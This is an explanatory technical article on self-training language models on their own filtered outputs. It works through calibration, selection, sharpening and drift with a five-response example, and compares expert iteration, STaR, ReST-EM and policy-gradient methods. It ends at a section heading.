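# Self-training on a language model's own filtered outputs, and how repeated rounds sharpen its distribution

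## Self-training loops, calibration and concentration

Self-training means training a language model on text it wrote. The model generates responses to a set of prompts, a filter keeps some of them, and developers retrain the model on those. Each pass through these steps is called a round, and the next round starts from the retrained model. The filter can be a program that checks answers, a rating, a vote among several answers, the model's own confidence, or anything else that decides which responses enter the next training set. Some developers run such loops on purpose, to improve a model or to avoid the cost of labelled data. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) points out that others do so by accident, because recent web text already contains text that models wrote.

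Repeated rounds of self-training tend to make a model's responses less varied. A model that spread its probability over several answers may come to put most of it on one. Sometimes this is the aim, because that answer is right, but in other cases the training has only increased the model's confidence in a wrong answer.

### A language model as a distribution

Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability it assigns to any whole response is the product of the probabilities of that response's tokens. To produce a response, a program draws tokens at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The base model is the model before the first round of self-training.

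Suppose a base model has five possible responses to a mathematics problem. Responses A (probability 0.40), B (0.20) and C (0.05) reach the right answer by different routes. Responses D (0.25) and E (0.10) give two different wrong answers. The mode, or most likely response, is A. D is second, ahead of B, even though it is wrong. If we instead group responses by final answer, the mode is the right answer, with probability 0.65.

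Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is the average of −ln p over the responses, each weighted by its probability p, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one response has all the probability and ln 5, about 1.61 nats, when all five are equally likely. Here it is about 1.42 nats, so the model's probability is spread widely over the five responses.

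Ordinary training produces that indecision. Developers train a base model to minimise log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose the training data contained the five responses in the proportions above. A model that matched those proportions would have an average loss of 1.42 nats, equal to the entropy. A model that gave A a probability of 0.96 and each of the others 0.01 would do better whenever A turned up and far worse the other 60% of the time, for an average loss of about 2.78 nats. Log-loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines this as a rule under which forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the distribution they believe.

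The gap between the two losses, 1.36 nats, is a KL divergence. For distributions p and q, the KL divergence is the average of ln(p/q), weighted by p, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Swapping p and q generally changes its value. To measure how far self-training has moved a model, one can use the new model's distribution as p and the base model's as q.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

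A model is calibrated when, across many prompts, the probabilities it assigns to answers match how often those answers are right. If the model in the example is calibrated, then among prompts where its most probable answer has probability 0.65, that answer is right about 65% of the time.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why training with log-loss, which rewards matching the frequencies of text, could also calibrate a model's confidence in its answers. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70% on a set of questions, but is right on only 60% of them. It could easily lower its loss by slightly reducing the probability of every wording of that answer on those questions, and training should find such an easy improvement. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment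 of this kind would lower its loss. Extending this result to real models is a conjecture, since it assumes that training finds every improvement that is easy to learn.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They multiply the probability of every response above some probability threshold by a factor s, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold minus the share of the training text that does. If the two shares differ, some other s lowers the loss. Equality of the two shares is a weaker property than full calibration, because it concerns a single threshold. Neither argument guarantees that the model's output is true, since a model fitted to text that often repeats a misconception will repeat it about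 as often.

There is fairly strong evidence that base models are well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from about half a billion to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 responses per question and grouping them by meaning. Nearly all the base models, including small ones, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Many models further trained to follow instructions were not, and these were typically overconfident. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that it was well calibrated before reinforcement learning.

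Some exceptions matter for self-training. When base models reasoned step by step through grade-school mathematics, Nakkiran and colleagues found them underconfident: the most common final answer was almost always right, but it made up only a weak plurality of the samples. Such a model could become better calibrated by concentrating its distribution a good deal. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) describes another problem, in which entropy per step rises and quality falls as a model generates longer text. The standard remedy is to cut off the unlikely tokens, which reduces diversity. Some loops also begin from a badly calibrated model. The 1.7-billion-parameter model that Sumit and colleagues used had an average confidence of 0.963 on a multiple-choice test but got only 57.3% of the questions right.

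Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as the sharpest distribution that is still calibrated. Sharpness means concentration, which one can measure from the forecasts alone, whereas checking calibration also requires the outcomes. A model that has learned more about a subject should be more concentrated on it, so a narrow distribution is not a fault in itself. The worry about self-training is that the distribution will narrow faster than accuracy improves.

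### Generating, filtering and retraining

In *Bootstrapping Language Models*, the blogger harsimony (2022) gives an early informal description of the loop, in which a model writes short-story prompts, writes the stories, is trained on them (perhaps only on the good ones), and repeats the process. Research versions follow a similar loop. In each round of *Break Step* (2026), the model continues 4,200 prompts, a quality filter keeps 2,100 of the continuations, and the experimenters train a fresh copy of the base model on those, so only text passes from one round to the next. Sumit and colleagues instead kept training the previous round's model on its own unfiltered answers to 3,000 trivia questions, so that changes to the model could accumulate from round to round.

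The retraining step commonly uses log-loss again. The loss still rewards matching frequencies, but now those of the kept responses, so the model moves toward the mixture of responses that sampling and filtering produced.

Sumit and colleagues show that training a model on exact samples from its own distribution produces no systematic change. The expected update is the gradient of the sum of all the model's probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always one. Narrowing must therefore come from some departure from this ideal, and their standard loop departed from it in two ways. It sampled with a top-p setting of 0.95, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, and it trained on each sampled answer twice. Over four rounds, the model's entropy per token on its own answers fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats. When they removed both departures,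 entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 and then 0.296, though they ran that version only once. Under the standard loop, confidence rose but accuracy hardly moved, going from 57.3% to 56.7% after five rounds.

The filter is the obvious place for new information to enter a self-training loop. In a reply to harsimony, the writer gwern argued that the main question about any such scheme is where its new information comes from. A program that checks answers supplies some from outside the model. A majority vote among the model's own answers supplies none, and in gwern's view can only bring out an ability the model already had, which makes it "a trick that only works once". Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that self-training without outside feedback cannot create information, and attribute the gain to computation. Finding the response that a model rates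 highest can be hard even when scoring a given response is easy, so training can make good responses easier to reach. Self-filtering can also entrench errors, because a model may accept its own flawed solution and then learn from it. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) therefore requires only that the solutions a model accepts be better training data than the unfiltered ones.

### Selection, sharpening and drift

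The distribution can narrow in three ways. The table applies each one once to the same starting distribution over five responses, to show how their effects differ.

| Response | Final answer | Base model | Selection: keep only correct responses | Sharpening: square and rescale | Drift: one possible sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.40 | 0.615 | 0.582 | 0.45 |
| B | right | 0.20 | 0.308 | 0.145 | 0.15 |
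| C | right | 0.05 | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0 |
| D | wrong | 0.25 | 0 | 0.227 | 0.30 |
| E | wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.10 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.10 | 1.24 |

Selection shifts probability toward responses that the filter accepts more often, whether or not they were likely before. The filter in the table is an exact check, which accepts every correct response and rejects every incorrect one. It removes D and E and keeps A, B and C in the proportions 8 to 4 to 1, so the rare route C gains probability along with the common route A. The new distribution's KL divergence from the base model is 0.43 nats.

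Sharpening is a shift toward responses that the model already favours, by its own likelihood or another measure of its confidence. Temperature gives the simplest case. It is a sampling setting T that raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so that a value below 1 favours likely outputs. In practice programs apply it token by token; the table applies T = 0.5 to whole responses, which squares their probabilities. The right answer gains here too, from 0.65 to about 0.74, but only because the model happened to favour it. C almost vanishes although it is correct, and D comes through much better than B. Had D been the mode, the same operation would have made the model worse. (The phrase "progressive sharpening" also names an unrelated effect in deep learning, the growth of the loss surface's curvature during training, which Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021),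 in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, described and which *A Journey to the Edge of Stability (2026)* still discusses under that name.)

Drift is random change in the shares of responses because each round trains on a finite sample, and it happens even without a filter or a preference. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works it out exactly for simple models that count words. If a form has probability p and the sample has M draws, its expected share in the next round is still p, but it has a (1 − p)^M chance of not appearing at all. Response C has a 36% chance of being absent from a sample of 20. A model that gives zero probability to whatever it has not seen can then never produce C again, and after enough rounds one response has all the probability. Population geneticists call this process the Wright–Fisher model,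 and *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning (2024)* draws the same parallel for rare words in language models. Neural networks seldom assign an exact zero, so their losses may be less permanent. Under drift, no response's share rises on average, but entropy still falls on average because rare responses are hard to recover once lost.

A real round usually mixes these effects, and selection and sharpening are the same thing when the filter is the model's own confidence. Accuracy on a single try doesn't distinguish the two, since both raise it in the table. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, is more revealing. For the example it is 1 − 0.35^k, or 65% for one sample and 98% for four. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples per problem,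 counting the c correct ones, and computing the chance that k of the n, picked at random, include at least one of them. For one of their models, the best temperature rose from 0.2 when k was 1 to 0.8 when k was 100, because staying near the mode helps with a single try, while more varied samples help when there are many.

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) measured pass@k for a model that wrote small text-editing programs and trained on those that passed an exact check. The trained model beat the base model with 8 samples per task, but with 64 samples the base model did better in all four training runs. The selection effect shown in the table cannot explain this, because an exact check never makes a correct response less likely on the prompt where it is applied. Something else must have narrowed the model's outputs. Perhaps the model lost rare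 solutions by chance, or carried habits from easy tasks over to hard ones.

For each step of the loop, we want to know which of the three effects it causes and whether that effect grows with every round. In the example, a second pass of the exact check removes nothing, but a second squaring raises A from 0.58 to 0.82, and a third would raise it further. Gwern's remark that the trick works only once was about ability, and it could be true even if the loop's distribution keeps narrowing for many more rounds.

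## Running the loop: expert iteration, STaR and ReST-EM

The best-known self-training procedures differ in how they generate candidates and in which model they retrain each round. Both choices affect how quickly the distribution narrows, sometimes as much as the filter does. Expert iteration, the earliest procedure covered here, uses a search in place of the usual filter.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration with a program that learned Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The program has a fast part and a slow part. A neural network, the apprentice, gives each move in a position a probability without looking ahead. A tree search, the expert, tries out many continuations and estimates which moves tend to win. A round has four steps:

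1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and records how often it explored each move.
3. A newly initialised network learns to predict those records and becomes the next apprentice.
4. The search takes the new apprentice's probabilities as a guide, which makes the expert stronger.

To decide which move to explore next, the search gives every move a score. Leaving out some refinements, the score is

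r/n + c·√(ln N / n) + w·π/(n + 1)

Here n is the number of times the search has tried the move, r is the total reward from those tries, N is the number of visits to the position, π is the apprentice's probability for the move, and c and w are constants. The first term is the move's average reward so far. The second favours moves that the search has tried less often. The third favours moves that the apprentice considers likely, and it shrinks as n grows.

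This gives the search an advantage over plain filtering, which can only keep or reject what the model produces. If the model gives the best response a probability of 0.001, a batch of 32 samples will include it about 3% of the time, and even a perfect filter will miss it the rest of the time. The search tries every move in the position at least once and returns to those that do well, so a low probability from the network only delays finding a good move. The search also gets more information from each problem. Checking an answer gives one result per finished response, whereas the Hex program ran 10,000 simulations per position and used the rules of the game to determine who had won.

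Search guided by a trained apprentice won 97% of games against plain search, while plain search with twice the simulations won only 56%. Later apprentices, without search, were clearly stronger than experts from earlier in training, so the play the network was imitating kept improving. The final program won 75.3% of its games against the champion program MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 iterations per move, and its learning curve had not yet flattened.

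DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero, using about 100,000 times as much training computation, and then applied it to chess and shogi with AlphaZero. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for its opponent Stockfish. AlphaZero needed fewer because its trained network directed the search toward promising moves.

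Imitating a search can still sharpen a distribution, depending on what the network imitates. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on only the move the search chose and another on the share of exploration each move received. The two predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of roughly 57% against the other. Training on the chosen move alone discards information about the next-best moves that the next search needs.

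### STaR: adding the answer as a hint

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adapted expert iteration to language models and replaced the tree search with an answer key. Given a few worked examples, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, writes a rationale (step-by-step reasoning) and an answer for each training question. The filter keeps the rationales that reach the right answer. For each question the model got wrong, the procedure adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint, asks for a new rationale, and keeps it if it reaches that answer. Each round fine-tunes the original GPT-J on both sets of rationales, and the resulting model generates the next round's data. The training prompts leave out the hint, so the model learns to produce the hinted rationales from the question alone.

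Without the hint, a question that the model cannot solve contributes nothing to training, and progress ends once the model stops solving new ones. The hint changes the distribution from which rationales come. Write x for the question, y for the right answer and r for a rationale. Unaided, the model samples from p(r | x). With the hint it samples from something closer to

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

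If the model reaches the right answer once in a thousand tries, then p(y | x) is 0.001, and conditioning on that answer makes a rationale that reliably leads to it a thousand times more likely. A model that followed this formula exactly would write the same rationales as one that sampled thousands of times without the hint and kept only its successes, but it would need far fewer samples. Real models need not follow the formula, and may instead write a plausible justification for the answer they have been given.

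The hint helped most on problems the model could rarely solve at first. GPT-J initially added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, and one round with hints raised this to 32%. Without hints, the model did poorly on numbers of each length until it had learned to add numbers one digit shorter. After 16 rounds, its accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples without reasoning.

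On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8% without hints and to 72.5% with them. Training GPT-J to answer directly gave 60.0%, and a GPT-3 model thirty times larger scored 73.0%. Hints made little difference on grade-school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% without them and to 10.7% with them. Hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training questions there.

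An answer check doesn't directly test the reasoning, which is a serious weakness when guessing is easy. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. Suppose that sound reasoning always reaches the right answer and unsound reasoning does so at the rate of chance. GPT-J's initial accuracy of 36.6% would then mean that its reasoning was sound on about 21% of questions, and that about 43% of the rationales that passed the filter had reached the right answer by luck. With yes-or-no questions and the same rate of sound reasoning, the lucky share would be about 66%. On addition problems it would be close to zero, because a faulty calculation seldom gives the right sum. The check is even weaker for hinted rationales, since the model can copy the answer from the prompt. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) dropped the hint in *Beyond Human Data* because,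 in preliminary experiments, it produced many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning.

STaR also sharpens the distribution by decoding greedily. It takes the most likely token at each step, so each question yields at most one unaided rationale, usually close to the mode. In the five-response example, if greedy decoding produced A, the training set would never contain B or C. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 instead of using hints, but the resulting models were worse. More varied sampling raised the chance of reaching a right answer by bad reasoning, and on arithmetic the model's written working degenerated into nonsense. Because the filter was too weak to remove such rationales, the researchers had reason to prefer greedy decoding, which narrows the distribution.

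*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) extends the hint. A separate model supplies the reasoning for questions that come with only an answer. The main model trains on this reasoning and on its own correct samples, which keep it from drifting too far. All the sampling happens once, before training begins.

### ReST and ReST-EM: sampling many answers

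*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to translation, where there is no single right answer to check. In a "Grow" step, the current model writes many translations of each source sentence, and a second network, the reward model, scores them. Several "Improve" steps then train the model on the translations that score above a threshold. The threshold rises with each step, for example from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model trains on fewer but higher-scoring translations. Each Improve step continues from the previous model at a lower learning rate, and the original human translations stay in the pool.

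On German-to-English translation, the average reward was 70.9 out of 100 after ordinary supervised training. One Grow step without filtering raised it only to 71.9. Four Improve steps raised it to 77.8, and a second Grow step with three more Improve steps brought it to 83.1. On another dataset, the second Grow step added just 0.8 points. Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model, but they rated the model highest after a single Grow step, although the reward kept rising after that. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model became less reliable as the translations moved away from those it was trained on.

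ReST-EM, from Singh and colleagues, is a simpler version for problems with checkable answers. In each round, a PaLM 2 model writes 32 solutions to each competition mathematics problem in the MATH dataset, or 64 to each programming problem in APPS. The filter keeps math solutions with the right final answer and programs that pass all the tests. At most ten solutions per problem enter the training set, so that easy problems don't dominate it. Training then restarts from the base model and uses no human-written solutions.

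The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps. In the first, the procedure reweights the model's current distribution p_t by the reward:

q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · p_t(y | x)

In the second step, it fits a model to q by minimising log-loss. When the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, this is the same selection as in the five-response example. A second round leaves the result unchanged if the model fits q perfectly.

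Later rounds helped on MATH, though less than the first. The larger PaLM 2 model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples reached only 40.3%, so extra rounds helped somewhat more than extra data from the base model. A likely reason is that an improved model solves training problems that had previously yielded no correct solutions. However, the differences are small, and training was too expensive to repeat the runs. On APPS, nearly all the gain came in the first round, and test performance fell in the second while training performance kept rising. Singh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since APPS has 2,342 training problems compared with 7,500 for MATH. Overall, ReST-EM added about 6 percentage points on each benchmark.

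The sampling settings narrow the distribution even when the filter is perfect. ReST-EM samples at a temperature of 0.7. If that temperature applied to whole responses and the model fitted its data exactly, response A's share in the five-response example would be 0.70 after one round and 0.88 after three. Selection alone would give it 0.62 after one round. Restarting from the base model does not prevent this, because the training data already reflects the narrower distribution. The cap can also exclude rare solutions. If ten correct solutions are drawn at random, the rare route C has a 45% chance of being left out.

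Despite this, the model trained with ReST-EM had higher pass@k than the base model at every k that Singh and colleagues tested, usually with the largest advantage at k = 1. In Strozzi's result, by contrast, the base model did better at 64 samples. Training can make a model's samples for each problem less varied and still increase the share of problems it solves within k samples, if it brings enough new problems within reach.

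### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Filtered self-training is a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a more elaborate kind that samples a small batch, adjusts the model slightly and samples again from the adjusted model. Havrilla, Du and colleagues compared PPO with expert iteration on grade-school mathematics in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their expert iteration has no tree search. It draws 96 solutions per question at a temperature of 1.0, removes wrong answers and duplicates, and starts training again from the pretrained model. They found this restart crucial for the best results.

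For models that had already trained on human solutions, expert iteration levelled off after two rounds. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a single greedy answer rose from 41% to 48%, while the best version of PPO reached 46%. Without the human solutions, expert iteration took four or five rounds to level off, at 31%, and PPO did slightly better at 32%. PPO needed about a tenth as many samples when the models had trained on human solutions, but the two methods took similar time to train. Cutting expert iteration to four samples per question removed most of its disadvantage in sample count but lowered its accuracy by a few points.

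Havrilla and colleagues concluded that neither method explored much beyond what the model could already do. Expert iteration raised the smaller model's pass@96 from 72% to 80%, but part of that gain came from avoiding a loss caused by longer training on the human solutions. The model scored 72% after four passes through those solutions and 76% after only two. The longer training also reduced variety, from 3.7 distinct correct solutions per training question to 2.9. Removing duplicates may also help preserve variety, since a solution that appears fifty times in the samples counts only once.

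A more recent comparison is less favourable to filtering. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared filtering with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. On a synthetic counting task, a model with 4 billion parameters started at 67.3% accuracy. It scored 66.9% after one round of filtering and retraining, 70.1% after three rounds, and 77.8% when trained with GRPO instead. Chaudhry had tuned the filtering method extensively but had not tuned GRPO.

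GRPO learns from wrong answers as well as right ones, and draws new samples from the current model at each of its 300 steps. The filtered data also came disproportionately from easy prompts. Hard prompts made up about a third of a mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples, and there was no cap to correct this. The result is evidence against treating the two methods as interchangeable, as the Llama 2 results might suggest, but it is not conclusive because it comes from one small model and one artificial task. With 64 attempts, the base model solved 98.0% of problems and the GRPO models solved between 95.7% and 96.7%, so GRPO did not extend coverage either.

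### Self-training in current models

STaR and ReST-EM used models that are now far behind the frontier, and developers seldom describe such a loop as their entire training process. In technical reports from 2025 and 2026, reinforcement learning usually produces the improvement, and self-training transfers it to a new model. *GLM-4.5* (2025) calls this iterative self-distillation. The developers run reinforcement learning on a fine-tuned starting model until progress slows, train a better starting model on the improved model's responses in place of the original fine-tuning data, and resume reinforcement learning on harder tasks.

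*Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar loop over multiple rounds, with a reward model as the filter. A sampled response replaces the existing reference answer only if it scores higher. The next stage of reinforcement learning then leaves out prompts that the new starting model always or never gets right. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) also describes adding responses from later reinforcement learning to the starting model's training data, partly to increase the variety of behaviour.

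*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) places one round of filtering between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model generates four responses per question, and another language model filters out those with poor reasoning. The developers also favour questions on which the remaining responses agree, and then train again from the clean pretrained checkpoint. Because agreement measures the model's own confidence, favouring it also sharpens the model's distribution.

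Other developers use the same step to merge several specialists. *MintAct* (2026), a model that operates phones, computers and websites, began with one specialist per domain, each trained with reinforcement learning. The combined model was then trained in a single round on about 90,000 of the specialists' attempts that a vision-language model had judged successful. *GLM-5* (2026) reports using expert reinforcement learning and rejection sampling (sampling answers and discarding the bad ones) to improve its fine-tuning data, followed by a final distillation across training stages to limit the loss of earlier abilities.

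*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses no filter at this stage. The combined model writes its own responses, and more than ten specialist teachers supply target probabilities for every possible next token. Training minimises a weighted sum of the KL divergences between the combined model and the teachers. DeepSeek used this method, called on-policy distillation, in place of the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as other models whose developers merge specialists in a similar way.

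*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) describes filtering whole responses as still standard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. On a test of repairing real software, discarding failed attempts added 2.4 percentage points, while keeping them but training only on the steps that a critic model judged sound added 3.7. Whole-response filtering can also leave very little data. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), only 221 of 1,320 attempts passed the checks in the first round, and 291 of a pooled 2,640 passed in the second. Both rounds improved on the starting model, but the first-round model did better than the second-round model in one of the two test modes.

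Stronger models seem to gain less from rejection sampling. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), leaving out that stage lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 5.7 points, but lowered the score of a 27-billion-parameter model that already scored 79% by only 0.8. Some developers train on other models' outputs instead. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a fine-tuning stage whose data came mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and for part of that stage the developers did not filter for correctness. Training on another model's outputs introduces a different distribution, so it does not necessarily sharpen the model's original one.

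The table sets out the choices made in the research procedures, where the settings are easiest to compare.

| Procedure | Prompts | Samples per prompt | Temperature or decoding | Filter | Starting checkpoint each round | Data kept | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration, Anthony and colleagues | Hex positions from self-play | 10,000 search simulations | Tree search | None; the network imitates the search | New network in the basic version | Latest round, or all rounds in one variant | 3 in the batch version |
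| STaR, Zelikman and colleagues | Sums, commonsense questions, school mathematics | 1, plus 1 with a hint after a failure | Greedy | Right final answer | Original model | Latest round's correct rationales | Until accuracy levels off; 16 for sums |
| ReST, Gulcehre and colleagues | Sentences to translate | Many | Random sampling | Reward above a rising threshold | Previous model | Samples and human translations above the threshold | 1 or 2 Grow steps, each with several Improve steps |
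| ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues | 7,500 mathematics or 2,342 programming problems | 32 or 64 | 0.7 | Right answer or all tests passed | Base model | Up to 10 correct solutions per problem, latest round | Up to 3 for mathematics; 1 was best for programming |
| Expert iteration without search, Havrilla and colleagues | School mathematics | 96 | 1.0 | Right answer, duplicates removed | Pretrained model | Correct solutions, added to earlier rounds' data | 2 after human solutions; 4 or 5 without |
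| Repeated filtering, Chaudhry | 73 counting problems | 64 | 1.0 | Right answer, duplicates removed | Previous round's model | All correct solutions | 3 |

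## Filtering with an exact check

In the ideal case, where the model generates unlimited samples for a prompt and retraining fits the accepted ones perfectly, the first round of filtering with an exact check removes the wrong answers. Later rounds leave the model's distribution unchanged.

### One ideal round

Let p₀(y) be the base model's probability for response y, and let Z be its pass rate, the total probability of all correct responses. Among N samples, about N·p₀(y) are copies of y and about N·Z pass the check, so each correct response makes up a share p₀(y)/Z of the training set. A perfect fit reproduces these shares, which gives

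p₁(y) = p₀(y)/Z if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

The new model is the base model conditioned on the response being correct. In the five-response example, the pass rate Z is 0.65, so A's share is 0.615. The probability of every correct response is multiplied by 1/Z, so the KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/Z). That is 0.43 nats in the example and 4.6 nats on a prompt with a pass rate of 1%.

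Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point out that p₁ is the closest distribution to the base model that is always correct. For any distribution q that covers only correct responses,

KL(q ‖ p₀) = KL(q ‖ p₁) + ln(1/Z)

The first term on the right is zero only when q equals p₁. Putting all the probability on A would also remove every error, but the divergence would be 0.92 nats, more than twice what is necessary.

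Conditioning on correctness can even make a distribution more varied. If a model gives one wrong response a probability of 0.9 and three correct responses 1/30 each, an ideal round raises its entropy from 0.43 to 1.10 nats.

In the second round, every sample is correct, so the check accepts them all. Z is now 1, and the formula returns the same distribution. The first round also left the odds between correct responses unchanged, because it divided all their probabilities by the same number. A was twice as likely as B in the base model and remains so after any number of rounds.

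A language model chooses one token at a time, so it cannot rescale whole responses directly. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out the equivalent change for single tokens. Training multiplies a token's probability by the model's chance of success after choosing it, divided by its chance of success before. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely, and one leads to a right answer 90% of the time and the other 30%. Their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. Training also changes the model's later choices, so both tokens now always lead to a right answer and a second round of filtering removes nothing.

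A model can fit the accepted responses imperfectly and still have a pass rate close to the ideal. If its loss on those responses is within 0.02 nats per response of the minimum, its pass rate is within 10 percentage points of the ideal, which follows from a bound that Russo proves.

The expectation-maximisation behind ReST-EM is a way to maximise ln Z, the log-probability of success, as Singh and colleagues show. Maximising it directly is hard because Z is a sum over every possible correct response. The method uses a lower bound instead. For any distribution q over correct responses and any model p,

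ln Z ≥ −KL(q ‖ p)

Generating and filtering sets q to the current model conditioned on success, the choice that makes the two sides of the bound equal. Retraining then moves p toward q, which raises the bound and therefore ln Z. In the example, ln Z rises from −0.43 to its maximum of 0 in one round. A real model cannot fit every prompt perfectly at once, so it may need several rounds to approach the maximum.

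### How policy gradients differ

Reinforcement learning can use the same check by giving a reward of 1 to correct responses and 0 to the rest, which means it maximises Z. REINFORCE, the simplest such algorithm, estimates the policy gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises Z fastest. It takes a small step in that direction and then draws new samples.

Russo shows that the first step of filtered self-training, which uses log loss on accepted samples, matches a REINFORCE step except in size, because the gradient of ln Z is the gradient of Z divided by Z. Self-training then keeps fitting the same accepted samples, so its target stays fixed, and if A's probability overshoots 0.615, further training lowers it. REINFORCE instead draws its next samples from the updated model. If A has become more likely relative to B, it also makes up more of the next batch, and nothing restores the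 earlier odds.

This effect is easy to calculate for a model that has a separate adjustable score for each response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Each policy-gradient step raises the score of a correct response y in proportion to p(y)·(1 − Z). A's score therefore rises twice as fast as B's at first, and the advantage grows as their probabilities move apart. The table shows the results of following the exact gradient, with no sampling noise, until the right answer has a probability of 0.99.

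| Response | Final answer | Base model | Ideal filtering and retraining | Exact policy gradient, stopped at 99% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.40 | 0.615 | 0.918 |
| B | right | 0.20 | 0.308 | 0.063 |
| C | right | 0.05 | 0.077 | 0.010 |
| D | wrong | 0.25 | 0 | 0.005 |
| E | wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 1.42 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| KL divergence from base (nats) | | 0 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

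The policy gradient moves the model further from its starting point and still leaves a few errors. If training continued indefinitely, A would end up with all the probability. Self-training can also drift toward A if each round stops after a few training steps, because those first steps also favour A over B, and the next round starts with A's increased odds.

The logarithm does not protect B and C, because on a single prompt, a method that maximised ln Z but drew new samples at every step would follow the same path as REINFORCE, at a different speed. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that maximising any increasing function of Z is the same problem when there is only one question. With many questions, the function determines how much weight each one gets. Averaging over the accepted samples for each question approximately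 maximises ln Z, REINFORCE maximises Z, and GRPO approximately maximises the arcsine of √Z. For the same small gain in Z, REINFORCE gives equal weight to a question with a 1% pass rate and one with a 50% pass rate, GRPO gives the harder question five times as much weight, and the logarithm gives it fifty times as much.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to Z itself, since a sufficiently flexible model would reach a pass rate of 1 with all of them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the logarithm on the grounds that its gradient includes every pass@k:

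∇ln Z = ∇pass@1 + ½·∇pass@2 + ⅓·∇pass@3 + …

Maximising Z keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most on hard questions, where a single attempt rarely succeeds. In the paper's experiments, a method based on the logarithm was up to 20 times more efficient than GRPO at using repeated samples at test time. This is a good reason to give hard questions more weight, but it does not show how a model should divide probability among several correct responses to one question.

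### The collapse theorems

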